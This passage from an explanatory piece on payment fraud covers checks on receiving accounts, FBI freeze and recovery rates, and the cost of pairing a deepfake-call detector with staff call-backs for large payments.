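A check on the receiving account needs no voice analysis and can work even after the victim has sent the money. In April 2025, a city government in Oregon lost more than 6 million dollars to a business email fraud. A month earlier, the FBI had asked banks to freeze the same receiving account after a fraud against a home buyer in Missouri. The receiving bank therefore asked the city's bank to confirm the instructions, which turned out to be fraudulent, and the city's bank recalled the payment.

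Speed matters for such recoveries. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team tried to freeze $1.16 billion from 3,900 incidents and froze 58% of it. Fideuram recovered a similar share, about 56%, and lost track of the rest after it passed through a chain of foreign accounts and into cryptocurrency. The FBI's rate covers only cases where it attempted a freeze, so the average victim probably recovers less.

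A detector works best alongside these checks, with an alarm prompting staff to add one they would otherwise have skipped. Staff may wrongly treat the absence of an alarm as proof that the caller is real. In the example with 10,000 risky calls, the strict detector passes 9,920, of which 30 are fake. The average loss in the FBI's business email complaints that mention AI was about 224,000 dollars. At that average, the 30 fake calls would cost 6.7 million dollars if they all succeeded. Calling back all 9,920 customers, at five minutes each, would take about 830 hours of staff time. For large payments to new accounts, the call-back is worth making whatever the detector's score.
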